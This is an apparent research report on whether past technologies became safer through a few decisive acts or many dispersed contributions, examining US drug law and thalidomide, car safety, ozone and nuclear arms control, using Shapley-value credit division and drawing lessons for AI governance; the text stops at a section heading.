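# Did Many Small Contributors or a Few Decisive Moves Make Past Technologies Safer? Medicines, Cars, the Ozone Layer and Nuclear Weapons, with Lessons for AI Safety

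## What is the dispute about, and what happened in the four cases?

Many technologies that once killed or threatened people on a large scale have become less dangerous. Regulators check new medicines before companies may sell them. Driving in the United States causes far fewer deaths per mile than it did in the 1960s, most of the world has stopped making the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, and fewer countries have nuclear weapons than politicians in the 1960s feared. Historians, political scientists and, more recently, people who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how such changes happen. Some credit a few acts, such as a law, a treaty or one official's refusal to approve a drug, while others credit many small improvements made over a long time, mostly by people who are now forgotten.

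The disagreement matters in practice because someone with limited time and money who wants to make a dangerous technology safe has to decide whether to add one more modest effort to the many already under way or look for the act that changes everything. Both approaches have advocates in AI policy. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to ban superintelligence now rather than wait for another warning shot. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, doubts that even a pause will come, because no company or country can risk stopping first. August, a professional auditor of AI systems, asks for registration of the most advanced models, incident reports on a legal deadline and independent audits. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First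 Amendment Institute, and argue that keeping AI under control needs no "drastic policy interventions".

A decisive intervention is a single act, decision, law or treaty without which the outcome would have been much worse or come much later. Dispersed contributions are many modest efforts by different people and organizations, none of which accounts for much of the outcome on its own.

### Credit, necessity and speed

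People who argue over which description fits a case tend to conflate three questions: how concentrated the credit is, whether any one act was necessary, and whether the change came suddenly or gradually. They can easily infer one answer from another. For example, they may reason that the change was sudden because the law passed on a known date, and that whoever pushed for the law must therefore have been decisive.

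The answers can come apart in every direction. If a committee approves a safety rule by five votes to four, each of the five votes was necessary, yet nobody would give one voter all the credit. An engineer may design a safety device single-handed and still not have been necessary, if a rival was a month away from the same design. Speed is no better a guide. Suppose one statute obliges manufacturers to cut a hazard by 3 percent every year. After fifty years almost four fifths of the hazard is gone, no single year stands out on the graph, and the whole decline goes back to one law. (How to divide credit among contributors is a problem of its own, and the available methods disagree.)

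The 1938 US drug law shows how far a sudden change can rest on the work of many people. In the autumn of 1937, 71 adults and 34 children in the United States died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a new antibacterial drug, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The maker had used a poisonous solvent. The following June, President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which introduced premarket approval, meaning that a regulator must clear a new drug before anyone sells it. *Elixirs, diluents* (1995), a medical history of the episode, presents the Act as Congress's reaction to the deaths, which would mean the change took less than a year.

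David Cavers, a law professor who had helped to draft the original bill, described a much slower process. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, written five months after the law passed, he called it "a campaign of attrition" that lasted five years and a day, from the bill's introduction in the Senate to the last vote in Congress. Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, started the campaign. Officials of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, supplied most of the ideas. They also assembled an exhibit of dangerous and worthless products that they could not act against under the existing law, which a columnist named the "Chamber of Horrors". Senator Royal Copeland, who later admitted he had not read the whole bill when he introduced it, steered it through session after session of hostile amendments and died four days after the final vote.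 National women's organisations kept up the pressure throughout, and fourteen of them jointly wrote a critique of one weakened version. The bill's opponents included makers of proprietary medicines, apple growers who sprayed their fruit with lead and arsenic, and for a time the magazine publishers, who feared losing advertising.

Cavers thought there had seldom been reason to doubt that some new law would pass, but he attributed the premarket clause directly to the deaths in the disaster. The drafters of 1933 had left the FDA as a policing body that acted after the event, and Cavers judged that a general licensing system would have stood no chance in Congress. After the deaths, the Senate passed a premarket requirement for new drugs without debate.

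*Part II* of the FDA's official history makes the larger claim that public outcry over the deaths drove the whole bill through Congress. That is hard to reconcile with what Cavers saw. The *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the law passed, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of it. Cavers admitted bias about the law's merits, but that gives little reason to doubt the observation about the newspapers. The disaster was probably necessary for the most important clause on drugs, but a new law of some kind would probably have passed without it, and the credit for that law belongs to many contributors.

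### Disaster, outcry, law

The usual account of 1938 follows a pattern common in the history of regulation. Something terrible happens in public view, people protest, and politicians who had ignored the problem pass a law. Carpenter and Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), called this a "commonplace assertion" among scholars of regulation. Their examples include Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which made it easier to pass the food and drug law of 1906, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of severe birth defects. They also list the lawyer Ralph Nader's attack on the car industry, which they say "purportedly" led to federal safety rules. Scholars contrast this account with capture theory, the view that regulation mostly serves the industries it is supposed to restrain.

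Popular accounts are less careful. *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026), an essay that draws lessons for the technology industry, retells the story of Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. General Motors hired private detectives to find damaging information about Nader, the company's president had to apologise before the Senate, the publicity boosted the book's sales, and Congress passed a safety law in 1966 (the essay says 1965). The essay pairs Nader with Frances Kelsey, the FDA pharmacologist who asked for more data each time the maker of thalidomide pressed her to approve it. By 1960 the drug was on sale in 46 countries. It harmed at least 10,000 children, very few of them American, and in 1962 Congress responded with a law that made companies prove their drugs worked.

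In these retellings, one person gets most of the credit. O'Shea (2020), in *Corvairs Do Not Exist Anymore*, writes that Nader can legitimately claim to have saved millions of lives, and in the next sentence that he "contributed" to a shift in public opinion. This dispute is mostly about the difference between crediting one person with the outcome and counting him as one contributor to it.

*What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster* (2025) also uses the pattern to forecast the accident that will bring AI under regulation. One of its precedents is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software faults gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and led to international standards for medical software.

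Political scientists call the trigger a focusing event, meaning a disaster or scandal that suddenly draws public and political attention to a risk. Thomas Birkland, who did much of the work on the idea, studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. The idea builds on John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable solution and a favourable political mood come together, usually for a short time. A disaster can get a problem recognised overnight, but somebody has to have a solution ready, as in 1937, when a bill had been waiting in Congress for four years.

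In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference draft, Birkland called his own earlier theory "rather mechanistic" and at best incomplete. He wrote that disasters can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but that they do not create new policies by themselves and may change nothing. He added that no one can tell how much attention an event will get until its effects have played out. This last point weakens the disaster story as a general law, because people who tell it start from the laws that passed and work backwards to the disasters, so they overlook the disasters that led nowhere.

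### Slow accumulation

The rival account credits many small improvements rather than a single turning point. *No silver bullet*, an essay by Jason Crawford on the blog The Roots of Progress, describes how this happened with fire. Large parts of cities regularly burned down until the end of the nineteenth century, but by the early 1900s the richer countries had mostly put a stop to fires on that scale. Pumps and hoses improved. Cities laid water mains with hydrants and replaced rowdy volunteers with professional crews. The telegraph, the telephone and eventually the smoke detector helped people respond sooner. Electric light removed most open flames but brought its own fire risks, so insurers set up a laboratory to test electrical goods. Building codes got rid of much of the flammable material. Crawford calls the result defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that one failure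 does not cause disaster, and expects AI safety to come about in the same gradual way.

Crawford says the same of roads and lists eleven measures, from seat belts and windscreen wipers to divided highways and campaigns against drunk driving. The list shows that many measures existed, but not how much each one improved safety. It would look the same if ten of the eleven had made little difference. To show that no single measure mattered much, someone would have to measure how much each one contributed.

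This account includes disasters too. According to Crawford, builders learned from the Iroquois Theatre fire of 1903 and the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire of 1911 to provide enough exits, keep doors unlocked and hang them to open outwards. So someone who thinks safety improved through slow accumulation can accept that a catastrophe produced a particular rule. The dispute is about how much of the total improvement came from such rules.

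### The four cases

The table sets out the four histories in which this report tests the two readings.

| Case | Hazard | Best-known decisive moment | Less-known contributors | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines (United States) | Drugs that poison people or do not work | Kelsey's refusal to clear thalidomide, and the 1962 drug law | FDA staff, consumer writers, women's organisations | Deaths and injuries from new drugs |
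| Cars (United States) | Deaths and injuries in crashes | Nader's 1965 book and the 1966 safety law | Car engineers, road builders, campaigners against drunk driving | Fatality rate (1.10 in 2025) |
| Ozone layer | Chemicals that thin the layer shielding the Earth from ultraviolet light | The Montreal Protocol of 1987 | Atmospheric chemists, Antarctic observers, makers of substitute chemicals | Output of these chemicals, and ozone levels |
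| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear war, accidents and the spread of weapons to more states | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970 | Scientists in private talks, inspectors, designers of safety devices | Number of nuclear-armed states (nine in 2023) |

The fatality rate is the number of road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles travelled. For nuclear weapons, the first attempt at international control, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. Countries later agreed on test bans and limits on the spread of weapons, and during the Cold War they shared technologies that make accidental or unauthorised use less likely, as *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* recounts. A commentary in Fortune (2024) gives much of the credit for arms control agreements to the scientists who met at the Pugwash conferences to find ways to reduce the danger.

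One reason for using these four cases is that each has a famous moment and a long paper trail, so both sides can find evidence in it. Nader and thalidomide are stock examples in writing on regulation, and the Montreal Protocol is the usual example of an environmental treaty that worked. People who think about AI have more specific reasons for being interested in the nuclear case. *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a course reading from AI Safety Fundamentals, includes an excerpt listing them: governments took the bomb's power seriously from the start, many people saw it as a threat to human existence, the science was complex and moving fast, and states were racing one another. Other selections are possible. RAND, the research organisation, compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and observed that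 people already use their answers to "what is AI like?" to justify particular ways of governing it.

Most people who write about the four cases count them all as at least partial successes. This limits what the cases can teach, since failures might look just the same up to the last step. The successes are also only partial. NHTSA (2026), the American road safety agency, estimates that 36,640 people died on the roads in 2025, even though the fatality rate was the second lowest since its present records began in 1975. Potter reported in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that another 16,750 people died in the first half of 2026, 2.5 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025. The ozone layer is still recovering. John F. Kennedy worried in 1960 that 10, 15 or 20 nations might be able to build nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. By 2023, four countries had given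 up the nuclear weapons they held, but nine others still had them.

The kind of evidence also differs between the cases. Tens of thousands of Americans die in crashes every year, so researchers can estimate the effect of a law or a new device from how the death rate changes afterward. They can't do that for nuclear war, because success there consists largely of a war that has not happened. Giving a treaty or a scientist credit for that means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

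## How can credit for a safety outcome be divided?

The simplest way to measure a contribution is the counterfactual test, which compares what happened with what would have happened if that contribution had been missing and everything else had been the same. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes this as the value of the world with a person in it minus the value of the world without that person. People use the test informally when they say that thalidomide would have reached American pharmacies if not for Frances Kelsey.

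This method works well when one person acts and nobody else could have done the same, but it gives absurd totals when several people depend on one another or when any of them could have replaced the rest.

### Where the counterfactual test fails

Suppose a safety law saves 100 lives, and it needed both a senator to sponsor it and a president to sign it. If either had refused, all 100 people would have died. Under the test, each gets credit for all 100 lives, so the total is 200 percent of the lives saved. If a committee approves a rule by five votes to four, each of the five voters in the majority gets full credit, and the total is 500 percent.

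This double counting can also distort choices. In Sempere's example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can pay for a project worth 15 units of benefit, or each can pay alone for a separate project worth 10. The separate projects are better because they bring 20 units in total. But each donor's counterfactual credit is 15 for the joint project and only 10 for a separate one, so donors who want the most credit for themselves will prefer the joint project.

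Now suppose that two people campaigned for the law, but one would have been enough to get it passed. If either had stayed at home, the other would still have succeeded, so neither gets any credit for the 100 lives saved. Sempere's example is Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently at about the same time. Dividing each person's credit by the number of contributors would correct the total for the senator and the president, but not for the two campaigners, because half of zero is still zero. Nobody gets the blame for some harms, for the same reason. If ten people each copy and release a dangerous AI model, and the first release does all the damage, each can point out that the other nine would have done it anyway.

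Both errors appear in arguments about history. Biographers of the senator and of the president can each write, truthfully, that the law would have failed without their subject, and someone who reads only one of the books will think that one person did it all. Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they show that each of many engineers or campaigners was dispensable and conclude that their work as a whole made no difference.

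### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that avoids both problems. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time, and that each adds something to what the people already present could have achieved by themselves. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of that addition over every order in which the contributors could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

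Here N is the set of all n contributors, S is any group that leaves out contributor i, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is what the group would have achieved alone. The term in square brackets is what i adds by joining S. The fraction is the share of all possible joining orders in which the members of S, and no one else, come before i.

Suppose a law, A, can save 100 lives, but only if at least one of two campaigners, B and C, persuades the public to obey it. The counterfactual test credits the law with all 100 lives and the campaigners with none, because if either campaigner had been absent, the other would have persuaded the public. To calculate the Shapley value, we list the six possible orders in which A, B and C could be added, credit the 100 lives in each order to whichever one completes a working combination, and average each one's credit across the orders.

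| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, A, C | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The law gets about 67 lives and each campaigner about 17, and the credits add up to 100.

The law gets no credit only when it comes first. With k campaigners, that happens in one of every k + 1 orders, so the law's share is k/(k + 1). The law is therefore credited with 75 lives if there are three campaigners and 90 if there are nine, in which case each campaigner is credited with about one. As more people become able to do the campaigning, credit shifts towards the one contribution that nobody could replace. So a large number of contributors is no evidence that credit is widely spread. Sempere gets the same split for a job with several equally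 good applicants, where most of the credit goes to the organisation that created the post.

This is the only rule that meets four conditions. The credits must add up to the total. Contributors who could swap places without changing anything must get equal credit, and someone who never adds anything must get none. If an outcome has two separate parts, each contributor's credit for the whole must equal the sum of their credits for the parts.

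Shapley's rule uses the order of arrival only to compute an average, so the real dates play no part. In Sempere's example, a government builds clinics and vaccinates 30 percent of the population, then a charity sends out reminders and the rate rises to 35 percent. Under the rule, the government keeps the 30 points it could have reached alone, and the two split the other five equally. They split them because the charity adds those five points if it arrives second, but the government adds them if the charity arrives first, since reminders achieve nothing until the clinics open. Accounts of a law that dwell on the final vote tend to favour whoever acted last, and the rule corrects for that.

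### Objections to Shapley credit

Shapley credit can mislead someone who is deciding what to do next. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit criticized a simpler rule, equal shares, with an example about a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift and save them. Three are available, and a passer-by can either join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If the passer-by leaves, a fifth person will take the fourth place. Equal shares credits each of the four rescuers with 25 lives, so under that rule the passer-by should join them. The ten others then die needlessly, because the miners would have been saved anyway. Dividing Shapley credit among all five possible rescuers lowers the figure to 20 lives, which is still more than ten and leads to the same mistake.

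Defenders of the Shapley value reply that this misapplies it. They argue that other people's settled decisions are facts about the situation, like the depth of the shaft, and that only people whose choices are still open should count as contributors. If the fifth person is certain to step up, the passer-by is the only contributor. With one contributor, the Shapley value gives the same answer as the counterfactual test, which is zero for joining and ten for leaving. Defenders add that decisions are often less settled than they seem. Charities and governments deal with one another year after year, and a charity that always waits for others to pay first may find that the others have started waiting too.

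Sempere also recommends using Shapley credit to make choices. For example, twenty people might each have to choose between an indispensable part in a joint project worth 100 units and a separate project worth 10. Counterfactual credit favours the joint project, because each person is credited with all 100 units. Shapley credit splits the 100 units equally, so each person gets only 5, and it favours the separate projects, which produce 200 units in total. This example is a good argument against choosing by counterfactual credit, but a weaker one for choosing by Shapley credit, because twenty people who can talk to one another can compare the totals directly.

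The replies defend the rule against Parfit's example, but they require whoever applies it to work out first what everyone else will do. Someone who has done that can see which choice leaves the world better off without dividing the credit. The Shapley value is more useful for judging afterwards how concentrated the credit for an outcome was.

Even then, a historian who wanted to calculate it would need a value for every possible group of contributors, which means eight groups for three contributors and more than a million for twenty. Computers can handle the arithmetic by sampling, but nobody can look up the values, because history happened only once, with everybody present. Any Shapley figure for a real law would therefore summarise many guesses. For the 1938 drug law, someone would have to guess what the women's organisations could have achieved with the FDA but without Senator Copeland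 or the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide, and then do the same for every other combination.

The division of credit also depends on who counts as one contributor. Suppose law A in the example needed both a senator and a president, and we list them separately. They now get credit for about 42 lives each, and the campaigners for about 8 each. The law's combined share has risen from 67 lives to 83, although only the list of names has changed. When Sempere splits the government in the vaccination example into ten bodies, all necessary, the charity's credit falls from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000. This is awkward for anyone who argues that dispersed contributions made a technology safe, because "car engineers" can be listed as one contributor or as ten thousand.

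### Replaceability and hastening

The examples so far treat an outcome as something that either happens or doesn't, but often someone else would have done the same thing later. Replaceability is how likely it is that someone else would soon have done it. Suppose an engineer invents a device that saves 1,200 lives a year. The engineer's credit depends on how much longer the device would otherwise have taken to arrive. If a rival would have had it a month later, the engineer's work saved 100 lives, and if the rival would have needed ten years, it saved 12,000. In both cases the engineer hastened the outcome. The engineer caused it in the stronger sense, and gets credit for every life the device saves, only if nobody else would ever have produced it.

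The debate about such delays has mostly been in the history of science. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any single inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 such cases. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's work, he argued in 1961 that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those with only one known discoverer. Some of his evidence came from the physicist and chemist Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again.

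Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, qualified the idea that discoveries are inevitable. Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody knows how many people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely, and a funder who cuts their number to avoid duplication may make the discovery "anything but inevitable". Merton also argued that second and third discoverers are useful, because some findings went unnoticed until somebody repeated them, and repetition helps confirm that a finding is true. He thought that other scientists would eventually have made the discoveries of a genius, but that it would have taken a great many of them to replace one genius. On this view, a person can matter a great deal even if others would eventually have done each thing they did.

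Merton's point about duplication also applies to safety work. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50 percent chance of developing a vaccine, and all three succeed. In hindsight, no single team was necessary. But before the outcome was known, adding the third team raised the chance of getting a vaccine from 75 to 87.5 percent, which may well have been worth the money.

Lists of simultaneous discoveries show that they happen, but not how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that a rival reaches the result first on about 2.5 percent of research projects. In structural biology, where nearly everyone deposits results in a shared database before publication, more than one team worked independently on 2.9 percent of proteins. If someone drops an idea and the chance that another person publishes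 it stays at 2 to 3 percent a year, Clancy calculates a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody will have published it after twenty years.

That estimate treats all ideas alike, but important ideas attract more people. If the yearly chance were 10 percent, Clancy's illustrative figure, the probability of a twenty-year gap would fall to 12 percent. Clancy thinks the fragile ideas are those that turn out to be important but didn't look important beforehand. This suggests that someone who investigates a safety hazard nobody yet takes seriously may be harder to replace than the winner of a race between five laboratories.

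In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) conclude more boldly from citation data that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, while funding and collaboration affect how and when they come. They took 12,564 influential papers that had largely displaced earlier work, and treated papers that displaced the same predecessor as versions of one discovery. A few predecessors had far more successors than Merton's statistical model would predict.

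That goes beyond the evidence, since a sample of breakthroughs that happened cannot include the ones that nobody made. Papers that look like duplicates may also come from the same author. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) counts a breakthrough as simultaneous whether different teams made it independently or one team spread it over several papers. The ten papers on which its measure of disruptiveness differed most from the standard index were all linked to simultaneous breakthroughs in this broad sense.

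It is harder to say whether a law was replaceable. Unlike two chemists who study the same reaction, who should get the same answer, two legislatures that respond to the same disaster can write quite different laws. The answer therefore depends on how specifically one describes the outcome. In 1938, the premarket clause was far less replaceable than a new drug law of some kind.

### Leaders who died in office

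It is difficult to test statistically whether individuals are replaceable, because people rarely leave important posts at random. Voters tend to remove governments during recessions, for example, so the economy may recover under a new leader who did not cause the recovery. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of a heart attack or a plane crash should have little to do with the economy. Of the 1,108 leaders in their data, from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 died in office. They left out the 28 assassinations, which may be reactions to events, and had usable growth figures for 57 of the other deaths.

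For each death, Jones and Olken compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. Because growth fluctuates anyway, they tested whether it changed by more than usual for the country. The variance of the changes was 31 percent higher than normal. By their estimate, a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about 84 percent of leaders, adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to growth every year. Growth was about as likely to improve as to worsen after a death, as expected if both good and bad leaders die. When they repeated the test with false dates, five or six years too early, they found nothing unusual.

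The effect came from autocracies, where the estimate was 2.1 points, and it was strongest where the autocrat ruled without parties or a legislature. There was no detectable effect in democracies. Democratic leaders may still have influence, because the method compares leaders with their successors and so in effect measures how replaceable they are. It will find nothing if a party replaces its leader with someone very similar.

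It also provides little evidence about any particular leader. China's growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent after his death, but Jones and Olken acknowledge that a single case like that could be a coincidence. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimates each leader's contribution and finds few that are statistically significant. Similarly, even good evidence that individual regulators sometimes matter would not establish that Kelsey did, and economic growth is in any case very different from drug safety or arms control.

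### Kinds of evidence

Researchers cannot rerun the history of cars or medicines with one contributor missing, so they have to look for other evidence. Five kinds matter most in the four cases.

The easiest to find is a break in a trend. A researcher extends the line from the years before a law and compares it with what happened afterwards. If deaths soon drop well below the line, something changed at about that time, but it may not have been the law, because a recession or a rise in fuel prices may have come in the same year. A law can also have a real effect without a clear break in the trend, if it works gradually or if companies that expect it change their products before it passes. The result also depends on which line the researcher extends, as in the argument over whether road deaths were already falling before the 1966 car safety law. False dates like those of Jones and Olken are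 a useful check. If the same method finds equally large "breaks" in years without a new law, it is probably picking up ordinary fluctuation.

Researchers can also estimate the share of the improvement that each measure produced. For seat belts, they compare deaths in similar crashes with and without a belt and multiply the difference by the number of people who wore one. But measures overlap, so their shares can depend on the order in which they are counted. Suppose belts alone would prevent 50 of 100 deaths, airbags alone would also prevent 50, and both together would prevent 75. If belts are counted first, they get 50 and airbags get 25, and if airbags are counted first, the figures are reversed. The average for each, 37.5, is its Shapley value. These estimates also leave open whether the credit for a belt belongs to the inventor, the manufacturer, the legislators who required it or the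 driver who wore it.

When a policy covers the whole world, there may be no place without it to use as a comparison, so scientists simulate a world without the policy, as atmospheric chemists have done for the ozone layer. A simulation can include slow and delayed harm that does not yet appear in any trend. Its weak point is usually the assumption about what people would have done without the policy. If output of a harmful chemical would have grown by 3 percent a year, it would have more than quadrupled in fifty years, but at 1 percent a year it would have risen by less than two thirds. Scientists cannot determine from physics and chemistry which rate is right. A model that leaves out the possibility of a later, weaker treaty or of voluntary cuts by industry will overstate the effect of the actual treaty.

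One way to estimate what would have happened without a safety measure is to look at countries that didn't have it. Thalidomide was on sale in dozens of countries while American regulators held it back, so births in those countries give a fair idea of what would have happened if the United States had approved it. Few comparisons are this clear, because countries that pass strict safety laws often differ from others in wealth, roads or hospitals, and any of these could explain a lower death rate. Countries also influence one another. If a manufacturer redesigns a car to meet American rules and sells the same model in Europe, European deaths fall too, so comparing the two makes the American law look less effective than it was.

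Lastly, historians trace decisions through letters, minutes, drafts and memoirs. This is often the only way to find out whether a given act was necessary, because these records may show who proposed a clause, which alternatives were considered and how close the vote was. David Cavers's account of the 1938 law is evidence of this kind. However, documents seldom show how many lives a decision saved, and memoirists tend to remember their own part best. Historians of nuclear weapons depend on archives the most, but governments can keep the papers these historians most need secret for decades.

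## Did a few disasters and laws make medicines safer?

In 1937 an American company could put a new medicine on sale without finding out whether it was poisonous. To make a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide, a chemist at the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a close relative of antifreeze. According to The Scientist, the company's laboratory checked the mixture's appearance, taste and fragrance, and the company shipped 240 gallons. Cavers pointed out that animal tests, or even a look at the published literature, would have shown that the solvent was lethal. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 105 people, including 34 children.

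The FDA assigned most of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the case and recovered nearly all the remaining stock, which may have saved as many as 4,000 lives. It had legal grounds to do so only because the product was labeled an "elixir", a name reserved for preparations containing alcohol, and it contained none. The company would have broken no law by selling it as a "solution".

A bill to replace the old law had been before Congress since 1933, but Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even under the bill's original draft. That draft would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the bottles, but only once they were on sale.

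The clause Congress added after the deaths changed this. Before selling a new drug, a manufacturer now had to send the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, its safety tests, the drug's composition and manufacturing process, and the proposed labelling. The Secretary could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or showed the drug to be unsafe. If the government did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling, although the Secretary could extend the wait to 180 days. Senator Copeland's version had been stricter, barring any sale until the Secretary had found in the drug's favour. The Act also let the Secretary exempt drugs that qualified experts were using in experiments. Both the time limit and the exemption became important in 1960.

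### Who turned the deaths into a law?

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin used the archives of the FDA, the American Medical Association (AMA), the congressional committees and Copeland to examine the belief that tragedies produce regulation. Carpenter took the argument further in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA. According to a former FDA employee who reviewed the book for Asterisk, it argues that the main force behind the 1938 law and its 1962 successor was the FDA and its allies in Congress, who shaped how the public understood each crisis.

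In the case of the 1938 law, newspapers at first gave the poisonings little space. The political scientist Keith Whittington, reviewing the same book in the Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, writes that the press treated them as a story about Black southerners taking a dangerous cure for venereal disease. Coverage changed after the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, distributed a photograph of a six-year-old white girl whose mother had given her the medicine for a throat infection. Wallace's official report on the disaster included the photograph and a letter from the mother, according to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*. FDA officials also took reporters along as they flew around the country seizing bottles, and argued that the government should license every new drug.

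The two reviewers disagree about who died. The Asterisk review describes the victims as mostly African-American men, while Whittington calls early press accounts of the victims inaccurate because the company sold the medicine nationwide for many ailments. Whittington is probably closer to the truth, since a third of the dead were children.

Officials could use the deaths quickly because much was already in place. The FDA had surveyed the makers of sulfanilamide in the summer of 1937, before anyone had died of the elixir, and an outline for regulating the drug followed, according to the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. The AMA had run a voluntary approval scheme for medicines since 1905, so the idea of vetting a drug before doctors relied on it was familiar. Cavers dated wider awareness of the old law's defects to two books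 by consumer writers, *Your Money's Worth* (1927) and the bestseller *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs* (1933). According to FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018), Ruth Lamb, who worked for the FDA, then turned the agency's exhibit of dangerous products into a book, which helped to win over many women's groups. When consumer activists dismissed an early compromise as "emasculated" and other liberal groups became discouraged, the women's organisations worked harder.

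Carpenter's account explains why the deaths led to a licensing clause rather than, say, a ban on one solvent. It explains less convincingly why Congress acted at all. Both houses had passed resolutions asking for a report on the deaths, and Wallace sent his, with the photograph, in response. Congress was therefore paying attention before officials had presented their full case. A historian who works largely from an agency's files will also tend to overestimate the agency's influence.

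The deaths had much less effect on the rest of the law than the usual story implies. Two of the worst fights over the bill came after the disaster, although Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that most of the arguments were over by 1937 and that the disaster hastened a stalled bill. In early 1938 Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, whose penalties were weak, and Cavers counted this as the reformers' principal defeat. That spring, apple growers who feared limits on pesticide residues won a clause that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts block a food or drug regulation nationwide. About six months after the poisonings, Wallace told Congress that keeping the old law would be better than passing the bill in that form, even though that meant losing the new controls on drugs. Only a late compromise between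 the two houses saved the bill.

Several of the Act's other protections for patients, including action against drugs that are dangerous when used as directed, dated from the 1933 draft. The deaths led to one clause, but it proved to be the most important in the Act.

### Thalidomide and Frances Kelsey

The clause had its hardest test in September 1960, when the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that had been on sale in West Germany since 1957. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. As a graduate student in Chicago in 1937, Kelsey had helped with the animal experiments that showed what made Elixir Sulfanilamide toxic.

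Kelsey reviewed the application with a chemist, Lee Geismar, and a pharmacologist, Oyam Jiro, who both found weaknesses in the parts they reviewed. Kelsey thought the clinical reports read more like testimonials than studies. Under the 1938 rules the drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so in November she told Merrell that the application was incomplete. The 60 days began again when the company sent more material, which she also found incomplete. Merrell contacted the FDA about 50 times, sometimes going to her superiors, but they did not overrule her.

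In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor whose patients had developed tingling and numbness after taking thalidomide for months. She asked Merrell why it had not told her about the nerve damage. In May, when she still had no evidence of birth defects, she asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy, reasoning that something that harmed adult nerves might also harm a fetus.

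Others found that evidence. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, traced a rise in babies born with missing or shortened limbs to thalidomide and warned the manufacturer, which took the drug off the German market within two weeks. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, reached the same conclusion independently and published a letter in *The Lancet* that December. Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962. Without Lenz and McBride, Kelsey's requests might only have delayed the drug's arrival in the United States.

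Thalidomide injured around 5,000 children in West Germany and 10,000 or more worldwide. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing advanced AI models much as drugs are licensed, cites the FDA's count of 17 in the United States. Some of the 17 mothers had obtained the drug abroad, but others had received it from American doctors. Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 physicians, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. The exemption for experiments made this legal, though many of the doctors kept no proper records and the "trials" served largely to introduce the drug before its launch.

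### Would another reviewer have stopped it?

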